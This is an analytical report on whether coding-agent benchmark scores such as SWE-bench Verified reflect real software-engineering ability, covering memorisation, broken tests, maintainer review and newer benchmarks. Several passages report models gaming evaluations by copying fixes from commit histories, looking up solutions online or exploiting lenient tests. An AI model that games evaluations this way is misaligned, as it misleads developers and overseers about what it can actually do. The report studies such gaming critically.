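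None of these tests measures how many points memory adds to a score. Chen and colleagues came closer by disguising the projects. Their software consistently renamed files, classes and functions, so that Django's QuerySet might become LedgerSuite. It also reworded the issue, shuffled the order of functions within files and rewrote the code near the bug. The program still worked the same way, with the same bug, and the original tests graded the result. The table gives the average over three disguised versions of each task.

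| Model | Original code | Disguised code | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | −6.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | −8.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | −11.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | −14.4 |

Gemini's loss probably overstates the effect on the whole benchmark, because it comes from only the 300 tasks with the strongest evidence of recall. For the other three models, renaming alone lowered scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the issue alone lowered them by two points or less. The models also had to search more when the code was disguised. In one Django task, familiar names saved the agent work but didn't determine the outcome. It submitted the same patch after 37 actions on the original code and 217 on the disguised version.

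Odd names could make code harder to follow even for someone who had never seen the project. To check this, the researchers disguised 110 tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) with or without the disguise. This is some reassurance, but chance could hide an effect in so few successes. GPT-5.4-mini lost about a quarter of its successes on Verified, and the same proportional loss here would have been only four or five tasks. In a separate test on 144 questions about three projects outside SWE-bench, the disguise lowered GPT-5.4-mini's answer score by 4.6 points and DeepSeek's by about half a point. Some of the loss on Verified may therefore come from less helpful names.

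Familiarity and memory together plausibly added roughly 5 to 10 points to these models' scores on Verified. No comparable measurement exists for the models that score above 90%. They may have memorised more, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest original score of the four and lost the least, apparently because it explored the code more thoroughly when familiar cues were missing.

### The short career of SWE-bench Pro

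In its February audit, OpenAI recommended that developers report results on SWE-bench Pro instead. Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing AI, had released it in 2025. The benchmark has 1,865 tasks from public, held-out and commercial repositories, according to *SWE-at-Scale* (2026), and they generally take longer than those in Verified. Most published scores use the 731 public tasks, which cover Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, as CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains.

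SWE-bench Pro's designers tried to avoid the get_annotation problem. According to *SWE-rebench V2* (2026), they added a list of requirements to each task, and the names that the tests expect, so that a correct fix wouldn't fail for giving a function a different name. Memorization also seemed to be less of a problem. When OpenAI ran its questioning procedure on SWE-bench Pro, it found fewer and milder cases of recall, and no model produced a complete gold patch word for word.

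*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, posted on the forum LessWrong the next day, audited 100 random tasks with help from Claude and found that many of the tests were too lenient. One task asked for users to be able to register without an email address, but both of its tests supplied one. Another task had a test that required the wrong answer. The software's developers had originally made the operator "is not one of" behave exactly like "is one of", and the benchmark copied the tests from before they noticed the mistake. The post also objected that the added requirements often described the developers' solution in more detail than the tests needed.

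The best models' scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. On 6 April 2026, Quesma (2026), a software company, listed GPT-5.4 as the best model without a specialised agent, at 57.7%. The next day Anthropic reported 77.8% for Mythos Preview, 24.4 points above Claude Opus 4.6.

OpenAI gave that figure in a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026. An automated filter read the tasks, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated each flagged task inside its repository, and a researcher made the final decisions, finding 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731). Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

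The true share could be higher, because nobody closely reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter passed. A maximum score is harder to work out from the July audit than from the February one, because some of the broken tasks raise scores by having tests so weak that an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers saw this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agent review put it at 4.1%. The other broken tasks have overly strict tests, missing requirements or misleading instructions, which mostly make a correct fix fail. Subtracting the weakly tested tasks leaves 24.7% of the benchmark in this group by the engineers' count and 23.3% by the agents'. A system that failed all of them could score at most 75.3% or 76.7%, respectively.

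The leading score of 80.3% is above both figures, just as the leading scores on Verified are above 83.6%. OpenAI found much less memorisation in SWE-bench Pro, so strong models may be passing some supposedly broken tasks by inferring what the tests require. They may instead have looked up the answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

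It is hard to say how much of the 57-point rise reflects real progress. The tasks were equally broken at the start and end of the eight months, so defects alone can't produce a rise of that size. But models could have become better at exploiting the defects, by copying fixes or guessing hidden requirements, and this would matter most near the top of the score range. The early part of the rise is therefore better evidence of progress than the last ten points.

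### What happens on new tasks?

A model can't have memorised the fix for a bug that nobody had reported when its training ended, so several groups keep adding recent issues to their benchmarks. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) introduced a benchmark with 1,319 tasks from 93 Python projects and a plan for monthly updates. The best documented of these benchmarks is SWE-rebench, run by the AI company Nebius. *SWE-rebench* (2025) explains that Nebius compares each issue's date with each model's release date and marks any result where the model might have seen the task. The company runs every model five times in the same scaffold. The collection had grown to 860 tasks by June 2026, according to Andriushchenko's *SWE-rebench leaderboard* (2026).

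In April 2026, the SWE-rebench (2026) leaderboard showed results for 57 tasks from February, drawn from 46 repositories. Claude Opus 4.6 came first with 65.3%, and GPT-5.2 scored 64.4%. Anthropic had reported 80.8% for Opus 4.6 on Verified, about 15 points higher than its SWE-rebench score. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February, so the model couldn't have trained on the fixes for most of these tasks.

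Remembered solutions may not explain all of the 15-point gap between Verified and the February tasks, because the February tasks also come from different projects and may be harder. On 48 tasks from January, Opus 4.6 scored only 51.7%, according to AI-Radar. Its score rose 13.6 points in February, and GPT-5.2's rose 13.4. Between the two rounds, SWE-rebench's operators removed a limit of 80 steps per task and began telling models the names of functions that some tests call. These changes, together with a different set of issues, moved the scores by nearly as much as the 15-point gap.

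The monthly samples are also small. With 57 tasks, the standard error for a score of 65% is about 6 points. The leaderboard lists an error of 0.66 points for Opus 4.6, but this appears to reflect only the differences among its five runs on the same tasks.

Comparing two models on the same new tasks avoids some of these problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, scored 60.0% on the February tasks. Opus 4.6 led it by 5.3 points on those tasks and by 3.6 points on Verified. The lead on the new tasks is about three issues, too few to establish that it was real, but these results give no sign that the newer model's advantage depended on remembering old fixes. The April leaderboard had no result for Mythos Preview, so we can't tell from it whether the jump to 93.9% would also appear on new tasks.

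Newer benchmarks still leave the latest models room to improve. Snorkel AI (2026), another data company, reported in July that Claude Opus 5 passed the behavioural tests on 62.1% of the tasks in its own Senior SWE-Bench. That was a 40% improvement on Claude Opus 4.8, which implies a score of about 44% for the older model. These tasks differ in kind from Verified's, and Snorkel designed them to be difficult, so the gap between this score and Opus 5's 97.0% on Verified doesn't measure memorisation either. Measuring it would require old and new issues from the same projects, matched for difficulty and checked by engineers for faulty tests, with the later history removed from every repository.

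## Would maintainers accept the patches that pass the tests?

The best evidence is that maintainers would accept a little over half of the test-passing patches written by AI models released in 2024 and 2025, after a correction for strict reviewing. Besides whether a patch works, maintainers care whether it is easy to read, follows the project's conventions and leaves other features working, because they may have to maintain the code for years. In a study published in March 2026, METR asked maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified to review AI patches much as they would review any other pull request.

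### How METR ran the review

METR recruited four active maintainers by email: two from scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 AI patches and 47 human ones. The patches covered 95 tasks, or 19% of the benchmark, and the models had scored about as well on these tasks as on the full 500.

The AI patches came from Epoch AI's runs of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of the 296 patches, 265 passed the benchmark's tests. The main analysis uses these 265 and assumes that maintainers would reject every patch that failed. The human patches were gold patches.

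METR put each patch in a private copy of the old repository on GitHub and didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written it. The maintainers either accepted the patch or requested changes, gave their main reason for any rejection, and estimated how close the patch was to being mergeable, from 0 to 100%.

Two of METR's choices favoured the models. It told the maintainers not to mark patches down for missing tests, and it removed debugging files the agents had left behind. The maintainers reviewed the patches without the automatic checks that normally run on a pull request, though METR told them the patches had passed tests.

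### Correcting for strict reviewers

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches (about 32 of 47), even though their own projects had merged all of them. They judged the average human patch to be about 90% of the way to mergeable, so many of the rejections were probably over small matters on which reviewers differ. The maintainers judged AI patches just as strictly, so METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%.

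Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks and passes the tests on 60, and maintainers accept 24 of its patches. The raw gap between the pass rate and the acceptance rate is 36 points. But the same maintainers would accept only about 68 of 100 human patches. Dividing by that human rate gives the model a corrected acceptance rate of 24/68, or 35%. The 60% pass rate needs no correction because human patches always pass the tests, so the gap falls to 25 points.

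METR's results are close to this example. Averaged over the five models, the gap was 34.9 points before the correction and 24.2 after it, with a standard error of 2.7. The two gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and that maintainers accepted their patches on about 23%. Maintainers therefore accepted about 39% of the AI patches that passed, compared with 68% of the human ones.

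The 68% is uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. Its 95% confidence interval is roughly 55% to 81%, which would put the corrected gap anywhere from 16 to 30 points. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches, since these were already part of their projects. If that made them more likely to accept those patches, METR's corrected gap is too large.

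The gap appeared in all three projects, at 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so the differences between projects may only reflect differences between reviewers. METR also tried a looser standard, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer judged it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. The models' scores were still only about half of their test scores, so strictness about final details can't explain much of the gap.

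### Why maintainers turned patches down

Many patches did what the issue asked but fell short on code quality, for example because they were verbose or ignored the project's standards. Others fixed the issue but broke something else. In the most serious rejections, the patch passed the tests but didn't properly fix the reported problem.

Those last cases suggest that some of the tests are too weak. Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues that also suggests this. Among patches that SWE-bench counted as resolved, 7.8% failed other tests that the developers had written, and 29.6% behaved differently from the gold patch. Different behaviour isn't always wrong, so the second figure is at best an upper limit on the share of wrong patches.

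The mix of problems changed from model to model. Maintainers accepted barely more patches from Claude 4 Opus than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but on many tasks where the older model had failed the tests, the newer one failed only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on code quality. GPT-5's code quality was well below that of the Claude models, but the benchmark scores barely reflected this difference, since 61 of GPT-5's patches and 63 of Sonnet 4.5's had passed the tests.

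The gap between test results and maintainers' decisions is clear when METR converts both into time horizons. Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was about 50 minutes when judged by the tests, but 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers' decisions. GPT-5's fell from 39 minutes to 2 minutes. All four figures are rough because the benchmark's tasks cover a narrow range of lengths.

### Does the gap grow as models improve?

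Across the five models, the test score rose 9.6 points a year faster than the corrected acceptance rate, with a standard error of 5.5 points. If that continued, benchmark scores would become steadily more misleading. But the result is significant only at the 10% level, and it depends heavily on GPT-5, the only one of the five that didn't lead the benchmark when it came out. Without GPT-5, the difference falls to 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a trend in either direction. In scikit-learn, the gap between test scores and acceptance rates shrank over time, though that result is noisy too.

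METR treats the evidence for the gap as strong and the evidence for its growth as weak. That seems right, since the gap is about nine times its standard error, while the growth is less than twice its standard error.

### One attempt, with no feedback

Each agent had one attempt and never saw a reviewer's comments, whereas human developers usually revise their work after review. The gold patches were the result of that process, so METR compared a model's first draft with a person's final version. METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing mergeable patches, and it thinks better instructions could fix many of the quality problems.

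The study also covers only one scaffold and one benchmark, and its newest model dates from September 2025. Maintainers' standards could shift as agents write more of the code they review. The finding applies most directly to the assumption that a score of 60% means 60% of an agent's first submissions would be ready to merge. The study doesn't show how many would be ready after a round of comments, which is closer to how people use these tools.

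### Tests that are too strict and too lenient

METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. OpenAI's audit makes that assumption look risky, because it found serious defects in 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, and most of those defects could make a correct fix fail. But when METR had maintainers review 31 failed patches from 27 issues, they considered a failed patch valid on only one issue (3.7%).

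Both findings can be true because OpenAI's engineers assessed whether a task's tests could reject a correct fix, while METR's maintainers judged particular patches, which could be unacceptable for other reasons. Suppose that on eight of the 27 issues the model had written working code that failed an unfair test. The maintainers accepted about 39% of the patches that passed the tests. At that rate, they would accept about three of these eight, with about a 12% chance of accepting one or none.

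The samples also differ. OpenAI selected 138 tasks that a strong model had trouble with, and unfair tests are probably more common among such tasks. METR's 31 patches came from a pilot and a later check rather than a random sample, and they covered only three projects. With so few issues, the 95% confidence interval around 3.7% extends to 19%.

Patches that the tests wrongly reject make METR's gap too large, because METR assumes that maintainers would have rejected them too. At a wrongful rejection rate of 3.7%, correcting for this lowers the gap from 24 points to about 22. At 19%, the gap would still be about 12 points.

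### METR's earlier review of 18 longer tasks

METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes a smaller study with a harsher result. Its 18 tasks came from two large projects, with 15 from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library, and three from Hypothesis, a Python testing tool. Each task had taken maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours, with an average of 1.3 hours. The human patches changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the 2026 study.

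Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the tasks in a basic scaffold, and 38% of its attempts passed the tests. METR's staff then reviewed one attempt at each of 15 tasks. Four of these attempts had passed the tests, but the staff judged none of the 15 ready to merge. All four passing attempts lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three had formatting or similar faults. One was also missing some core functionality.

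One task was to write a function that cuts a piece out of a string without splitting an emoji in two. Claude's version worked exactly like the human one and passed all 26 tests. But it was longer, checked its inputs unnecessarily and didn't use the library's existing function for counting such characters. It also lacked proper tests and documentation. METR estimated that a person could fix all this in 15 minutes.

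The four patches that passed would take an estimated 26 minutes each to repair, on average, about a third of the time the original work took. So a patch that nobody would merge can still save time, if finding its faults doesn't take too long. METR thought the need for such repairs partly explained why AI tools had slowed experienced developers down in a separate trial it ran.

These results can't be compared with a score on Verified. The tasks were larger, and METR's staff counted missing tests against the agent, but the maintainers in the 2026 study did not. The reviewers weren't maintainers of the projects, and both projects have unusually high standards. The sample also included only four patches that passed the tests. Even if maintainers would accept half of all such patches, a sample of four would contain no acceptable ones about one time in 16.

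### Where the 35% to 64% figure comes from

AI agents also submit pull requests to live projects. In *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025) collected 456,535 of these pull requests but calculated acceptance rates for only 7,122, from 856 popular repositories. Their much-repeated result is an acceptance rate of 35% to 64%. Gorinova and colleagues contrast this with scores above 70% on Verified, but they wrongly attribute it to 456,000 pull requests in 61,000 repositories.

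The rates range from 35% for GitHub Copilot to 64% for OpenAI Codex. The table below gives slightly different rates, along with rejections, from another part of the same paper. Its last column is calculated from the first two.

| Who or what wrote the pull request | Accepted | Rejected | Accepted, as a share of those decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 76.8% | 16.1% | 83% |
| OpenAI Codex | 65.3% | 21.3% | 75% |
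| Claude Code | 52.5% | 32.7% | 62% |
| Cursor | 51.4% | 21.5% | 71% |
| Devin | 48.9% | 48.4% | 50% |
| GitHub Copilot | 38.2% | 32.1% | 54% |

Nearly 30% of Copilot's pull requests were neither accepted nor rejected, presumably because they were still open when data collection ended in June 2025. Copilot's 38.2% acceptance rate includes all of them as failures. If we leave them out, its rate rises above Devin's.

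Li and colleagues later expanded their AIDev dataset to 932,791 pull requests, and other researchers have drawn different samples from it. Copilot's acceptance rate is 45% in *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) and 68.0% in *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026). With reported rates ranging from 35% to 68%, Copilot has no single acceptance rate to compare with a benchmark score.

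A merge on GitHub often doesn't mean that a maintainer read the code and approved it. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (Russo, 2026) found that projects merged 57.7% of accepted agent pull requests within six minutes. Only 39.7% of all agent pull requests drew a review or comment from an account other than the author's. Sometimes the developer who launched the agent also merges its work. Such merges could make the acceptance rate higher than it would be under careful review.

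The outcome also depends on which repository receives an agent's pull request. Russo found that differences between repositories accounted for about two-fifths of the variation in waiting times, after adjusting for differences between pull requests and agents. Rejection rates also varied more between repositories for agents' pull requests than for people's.

Agents on a benchmark all face the same tasks, but here developers also choose what to give each agent. In the 2025 study, 21% of Codex's pull requests concerned documentation, and maintainers accepted 88.6% of those. Maintainers can also reject good code because they don't want the feature. The 76.8% acceptance rate for human pull requests is a more useful comparison than a score on Verified because it comes from largely the same repositories, but people and agents were still doing different work.

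### Results with models from 2026

Nobody seems to have repeated METR's blind review with newer models. In METR's data, the corrected acceptance rate was about 58% of the test score. At that ratio, a test score of 95% would mean an acceptance rate of about 55%, but there is little reason to expect the ratio to hold, since code quality improved noticeably between Claude 4 Opus and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out a few months apart.

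The closest substitute is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, the company behind the Devin agent. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the benchmark tries to grade automatically whether a project would merge a patch. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote 150 tasks, spending more than 40 hours on each. They also wrote grading criteria for every task and marked some as blockers, which a patch must meet for them to merge it. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is a weighted total of the criteria it meets.

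Programs run the maintainers' tests, check for changes to unrelated files, and run the agent's own tests on the old code, where a useful test should fail. A language model grades qualities such as readability. Another language model can adapt the maintainers' tests to the names used in a patch, so that a correct fix doesn't fail just because it uses different names.

In one task, an agent has to send every warning in a program through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly sent only the first line of longer warnings through it and printed the remaining lines directly. The user sees the same text either way, but if someone later changed the function to send warnings elsewhere, only the first line of a longer warning would go there. The maintainer had classed this flaw as one that blocks merging, so the patch scored zero. The patch would have passed an ordinary test of the output,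 and another maintainer might have merged it with a comment.

When Cognition launched the benchmark in June 2026, Opus 4.8 led with 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* reports a score of about 30% for Claude Fable 5, presumably on the hardest 50, since Opus 4.8 had already scored higher than that on the two larger sets. Cognition's team first suspected a bug, then decided that the model really was better in daily use, a conclusion that both companies stood to gain from.

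Cognition has revised the benchmark twice. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the first revision gives zero to runs where the agent looked up a solution on the internet. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0*, published in October 2026, introduces larger tasks from more projects, with reference solutions that change 89% more lines on average. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on version 1.1 and 45.5% on version 2.0, and GPT-6 Astra fell from 53.3% to 42.8%. Because patches that fail a blocker score zero and no patch can score above 100%, Opus 5.5 must have cleared all the blockers in at least 45.5% of its attempts on version 2.0.

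Other models fell much further. SWE-2 dropped from 50.0% to 23.9%, going from third to last among the six models Cognition compared. The six scores spanned less than 8 points on version 1.1 and almost 22 on version 2.0. Larger tasks may separate the models better, or some developers may have tuned their models to the kind of task in the older version. Either way, similar scores on version 1.1 didn't mean similar ability to write mergeable code.

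No maintainer reads the patches that FrontierCode grades, so the grades are predictions of whether maintainers would accept them. *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools* (Berndt, Ralph and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers still need to validate the link between such scores and code quality. One way would be to show a sample of graded patches to maintainers who hadn't written the criteria. Outsiders can't easily do this, because Cognition keeps the tasks private to stop models from training on them.

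Snorkel AI also grades quality in its Senior SWE-Bench and reports the share of "tasteful" solutions. In July 2026 Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tied for first place at 34.7%. Opus 5 passed the behavioural tests on 62.1% of the tasks, so if every tasteful solution also passed those tests, about 56% of its working solutions were tasteful. That is close to METR's 58% for much older models, but the tasks and judges were so different that the match may be a coincidence. Each of the three models solved 33 tasks tastefully, but all three did so on only 13 tasks, and at least one did so on 55. Someone who ran all three could get many more good patches than any one model produced, but would need a way to identify them.

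## Does success on GitHub issues carry over to other software work?

Success on GitHub issues carries over fairly well to larger changes in private code, as long as the agent gets a complete description of the task, but poorly when the agent has to find out what people want or when several pieces of work must all be right. Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks that differ from SWE-bench in several ways at once, so few results show how much any one difference lowers performance.

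### What the benchmarks leave out

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability people think it measures. In October 2026, Berndt and colleagues examined nine coding benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google used to report on GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. One had too little documentation to assess. For six of the other eight, the reviewers found no explicit statement of what the benchmark measures and had to infer it from the tasks. Seven of the eight report a pass rate, and only two, FrontierCode and SWE Atlas, also grade qualities such as how easy the code is to maintain.

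A high pass rate is good evidence that an agent can write code to a given description. Berndt and colleagues argue that it doesn't establish that the agent can work out requirements, design a system's architecture, review code or maintain existing software. They object to treating a pass rate as a measure of software engineering in general without evidence that the tasks cover it, but they don't conclude that any of the benchmarks is invalid.

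SWE Atlas covers some of the missing work with 284 tasks: 124 questions about how a codebase works, 90 test-writing tasks and 70 refactorings. In a test-writing task, the agent gets a repository that lacks some important tests and has to decide what to check. According to Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas*, the top models score under 45% on the test-writing tasks. That figure may be out of date, because Scale Labs changed the tasks in July 2026 after seeing models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 look up the projects' own fixes.

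Tasks with the same label can also involve quite different work. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan, 2026) compares five benchmarks, three of which test "feature implementation". In FEA-Bench, the agent adds new functions or classes and receives their names in advance. In FeatBench, it modifies existing functions and gets no such hints. In FeatureBench, it restores a feature from which the designers have deleted at least 100 lines. A good score on FEA-Bench is therefore weak evidence that an agent could build a feature from a request that names no functions.

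Shayanfar and colleagues also analysed 14,922 runs by six Claude and Qwen agents. The agents tended to succeed when the human solution was less spread out across the repository and touched less central code. Most fixes in Verified change a single file, so its scores probably overstate how well agents would do on far-reaching changes.

### Vaguer requests

*RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to isolating a single difference, because it changes the request and leaves the code and tests alone. It first compared 718 requests that developers had typed to coding agents with 1,229 problem statements from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. In 88% of the real requests, the developer gave only the problem or the desired feature, perhaps with a minor detail such as a link. Only 7% of the benchmark problems gave so little. One of the paper's examples of such a request is "Server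 crashes on empty input, fix it."

The researchers then rewrote 381 of the benchmark problems to resemble real users' requests. They used a language model to sort each problem's text by type of information, kept only the types that real users normally provide, and rephrased the result casually. The success rates of all seven models they tested fell, by an average of 6.4 percentage points. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best of the seven, fell from 53.9% to 45.9%. The average drop was 9.1 points on bug fixes and 3.7 on features.

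Casual wording had little to do with this, since no model's score changed significantly when Kim and colleagues changed the style but kept all the information. Steps for reproducing a bug and details of the user's set-up made no measurable difference either. But scores on bug fixes were 8 points higher with a statement of the correct behaviour.

A crash on empty input could be fixed by returning nothing, showing an error or using a default value, but the hidden tests might accept only one of these fixes. Agents probably lost some points for working code because they guessed a different behavior from the one the project's developers chose.

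Kim and colleagues didn't test the best current models, so we don't know how much those models' scores would fall. The seven models they tested lost between 10% and 16% of their original successes. The same proportional loss would reduce a score of 95% to between 80% and 85%, but stronger models may be better at inferring what the user wants from the surrounding code.

RealSWE also gives the agent a single message, while a real user can answer questions or correct a bad guess. Slinko, Golubev and Titov collected 4,782 agent sessions from users of JetBrains programming tools for *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (2026). A third of the sessions had at least three user messages, and in these, people switched between asking about the code, planning, reviewing, refactoring and running things. A user may therefore need only one more message to supply a missing detail,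 but the agent also has to do kinds of work that a GitHub-issue benchmark doesn't test.

### Changes across several repositories

Large software projects often keep their code in several repositories, and one feature may need changes in more than one of them. *WideSWE* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 120 tasks of this kind, half bug fixes and half features. The agent can see all the repositories that need changes and up to 20 others, and has to decide which to edit. It completes a task only if every test passes in every repository that needed a change. The researchers removed tests that required a particular function name, the exact text of an error message or a feature nobody had requested, so failures here are less likely to be due to unfair tests than failures in SWE-bench.

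GPT-5.6 Sol did best, completing 42.5% of the tasks in Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line agent. In Claude Code, the same model completed 32.5%. Claude Opus 5, which resolved 97.0% of Verified in Vals AI's tests, completed 35.0%.

But GPT-5.6 Sol got at least one repository right in 83.3% of the tasks, and it succeeded in 63.6% of the individual repositories. The 120 tasks involve 253 repositories, so at least 107 tasks involve exactly two. If a model has a 63.6% chance of success in each of two repositories, and the chances are independent, it will get both right about 40% of the time, which is close to the actual 42.5%. So the drop from 63.6% to 42.5% is about what we would expect from requiring two successes instead of one.

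Working across repositories also creates a new way to fail, because an agent can miss a repository that needs changing. GPT-5.6 Sol did this in 26 of its 69 failures. One task called for changes to the Go, Python and Ruby versions of Sentry, an error-monitoring tool with separate repositories for different programming languages, but the agent changed only the Go version. In another 41 failures, it edited all the right repositories but got something wrong.

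Wang and colleagues tested whether a narrower job would help by running GPT-5.6 Sol separately in each repository that needed a change, which effectively told the model where to work. On 89 of the tasks, it completed 32 this way, compared with 36 when it worked on all the repositories together. The separate runs succeeded on 8 tasks that the combined runs failed, and the combined runs succeeded on 12 that the separate runs failed, a difference that could easily be chance. Working separately recovered some work that the agent had previously overlooked, but the agent could no longer consult related code in the other repositories.

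### Unpublished tasks and private code

DeepSWE uses 113 newly written tasks for 91 active open-source projects to rule out memorised solutions. Its tests check how the software behaves. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* reports that by early October 2026, Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 had all scored between 71.4% and 72.3% on the current version of DeepSWE.

ExpertCrowd-SWE is a benchmark of 100 unpublished tasks written by freelance engineers from the Toptal network who already knew the projects. The requests are short, with a median of 148 words, but the median solution changes 471 lines. With partial credit, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra scored 63.7%, but only 26.6% of Opus 5.5's attempts and 23.4% of Astra's earned full credit.

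Those low rates don't show how the models would do on typical engineering work, because Toptal selected the tasks for being difficult for current models. The comparison between models is more informative, because it suggests that a near tie on one coding benchmark doesn't guarantee a near tie on another. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was within a point of the leader on DeepSWE, but scored 32.5% on ExpertCrowd-SWE, less than half of Opus 5.5's score. The two benchmarks differ in their scaffolds and grading as well as their tasks, so it isn't clear which difference is responsible.

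Both benchmarks use public projects, whose existing code was probably in the models' training data. Private code is a better test of whether a model can work in an unfamiliar codebase. The most encouraging result on private code comes from Snowflake, a cloud database company, which built a benchmark called SnowPR from 65 of its own merged pull requests. All but three come from a single repository with about 17 million lines of code, not counting tests. The human solutions change 262 lines on average, about eight times as many as in the original SWE-bench.

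Claude Opus 5, running in Snowflake's own coding agent, solved 62 of the 65 tasks at least once in three tries. This is strong evidence against the idea that high scores depend entirely on familiar public code. But several features of the test made success more likely:

- Snowflake was testing its own product, in a mode that customers can't yet use, on tasks it had chosen.
- One success in three tries is a lenient standard. An agent with an independent 80% chance on each try would solve 99% of tasks at least once.
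- The descriptions name every new class and method that the hidden tests use, so an agent can't fail by choosing a different name.
- Snowflake's selection process rejected pull requests that needed more explanation than a description could provide.

Snowflake reports that changes to Java code alone passed in 80% of attempts, while changes that span Java and C++ passed in 55%. The second figure may be based on very few tasks, since Snowflake lists only two in the product area that spans both languages.

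Specific Labs' *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026), which is separate from RealSWE, gives a much lower result on private code. Claude Fable 5.1 came first with 38.8%, or 31 successes in 80 attempts. The tasks come from companies' production systems and involve work such as billing, calculating taxes and migrating customers. Agents have to discover each company's own rules, which may explain part of the gap between this result and Snowflake's. But there are only ten tasks, so the standard error from the choice of tasks could be as high as 15 points.

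### Requirements that colleagues hold

*SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) tested eleven models on a job that includes finding out what to build. Each of the 101 assignments places the agent in a simulated software company with 26 colleagues, who have different responsibilities and limited knowledge. The agent starts with a handoff note of about 200 words. On average, six colleagues hold the important requirements between them (Cornelißen, 2026, *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team*). The agent has to question them, resolve contradictions, write and test the code, and report on its work.

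On the SWE-CoWork benchmark, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 passed about 63% of the fail-to-pass tests but completed only 8 and 7 of the 101 assignments, respectively. The other models completed at most 1%. Lordwind (2026) reported these results in *В бенчмарке SWE-CoWork агенты не смогли выполнить и 8% реальных задач*, a post on a Russian Linux news site.

The agents usually asked the right colleague. Opus 5.5 sent 93% of its first questions about an item to the colleague responsible for it, yet it obtained only 64% of the requirements colleagues held. One reason is that agents did not follow up when a colleague put off answering. They also left out parts of requirements they had obtained.

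### What all-or-nothing scoring does

Part of the difference between these benchmarks comes from how they count success. Snowflake's *A Data Engineering Benchmark for AI Agents* scores the same runs in two ways. Claude Opus 5, which had to build and repair data pipelines, succeeded in 73.8% of individual tries, but in all three tries on only 64.1% of the tasks. The table compares the results with Vals AI's score for SWE-bench Verified.

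| Benchmark | Type of task | Model | What counts as success | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Clear GitHub issues | Claude Opus 5 | All tests pass | 97.0% |
| RealSWE | Original issues | DeepSeek V4 Pro | All tests pass | 53.9% |
| RealSWE | Short, realistic requests | DeepSeek V4 Pro | All tests pass | 45.9% |
| WideSWE | Changes in several repositories | GPT-5.6 Sol | All tests pass in one repository | 63.6% |
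| WideSWE | Changes in several repositories | GPT-5.6 Sol | All tests pass in every repository | 42.5% |
| DeepSWE | New tasks in public projects | Four leading models | All tests pass | 71.4–72.3% |
| ExpertCrowd-SWE | New tasks chosen for difficulty | Claude Opus 5.5 | Partial credit | 67.3% |
| ExpertCrowd-SWE | New tasks chosen for difficulty | Claude Opus 5.5 | Full credit | 26.6% |
| SnowPR | Private code, clear descriptions | Claude Opus 5 | All tests pass in at least one of three tries | 95.4% |
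| Real-SWE | Private code, company-specific rules | Claude Fable 5.1 | Task resolved, averaged over eight tries | 38.8% |
| data-eng-bench | Data pipelines | Claude Opus 5 | Success in a single try | 73.8% |
| data-eng-bench | Data pipelines | Claude Opus 5 | Success in all three tries | 64.1% |
| SWE-CoWork | Requirements held by colleagues | GPT-6 Astra | Share of fail-to-pass tests passed | about 63% |
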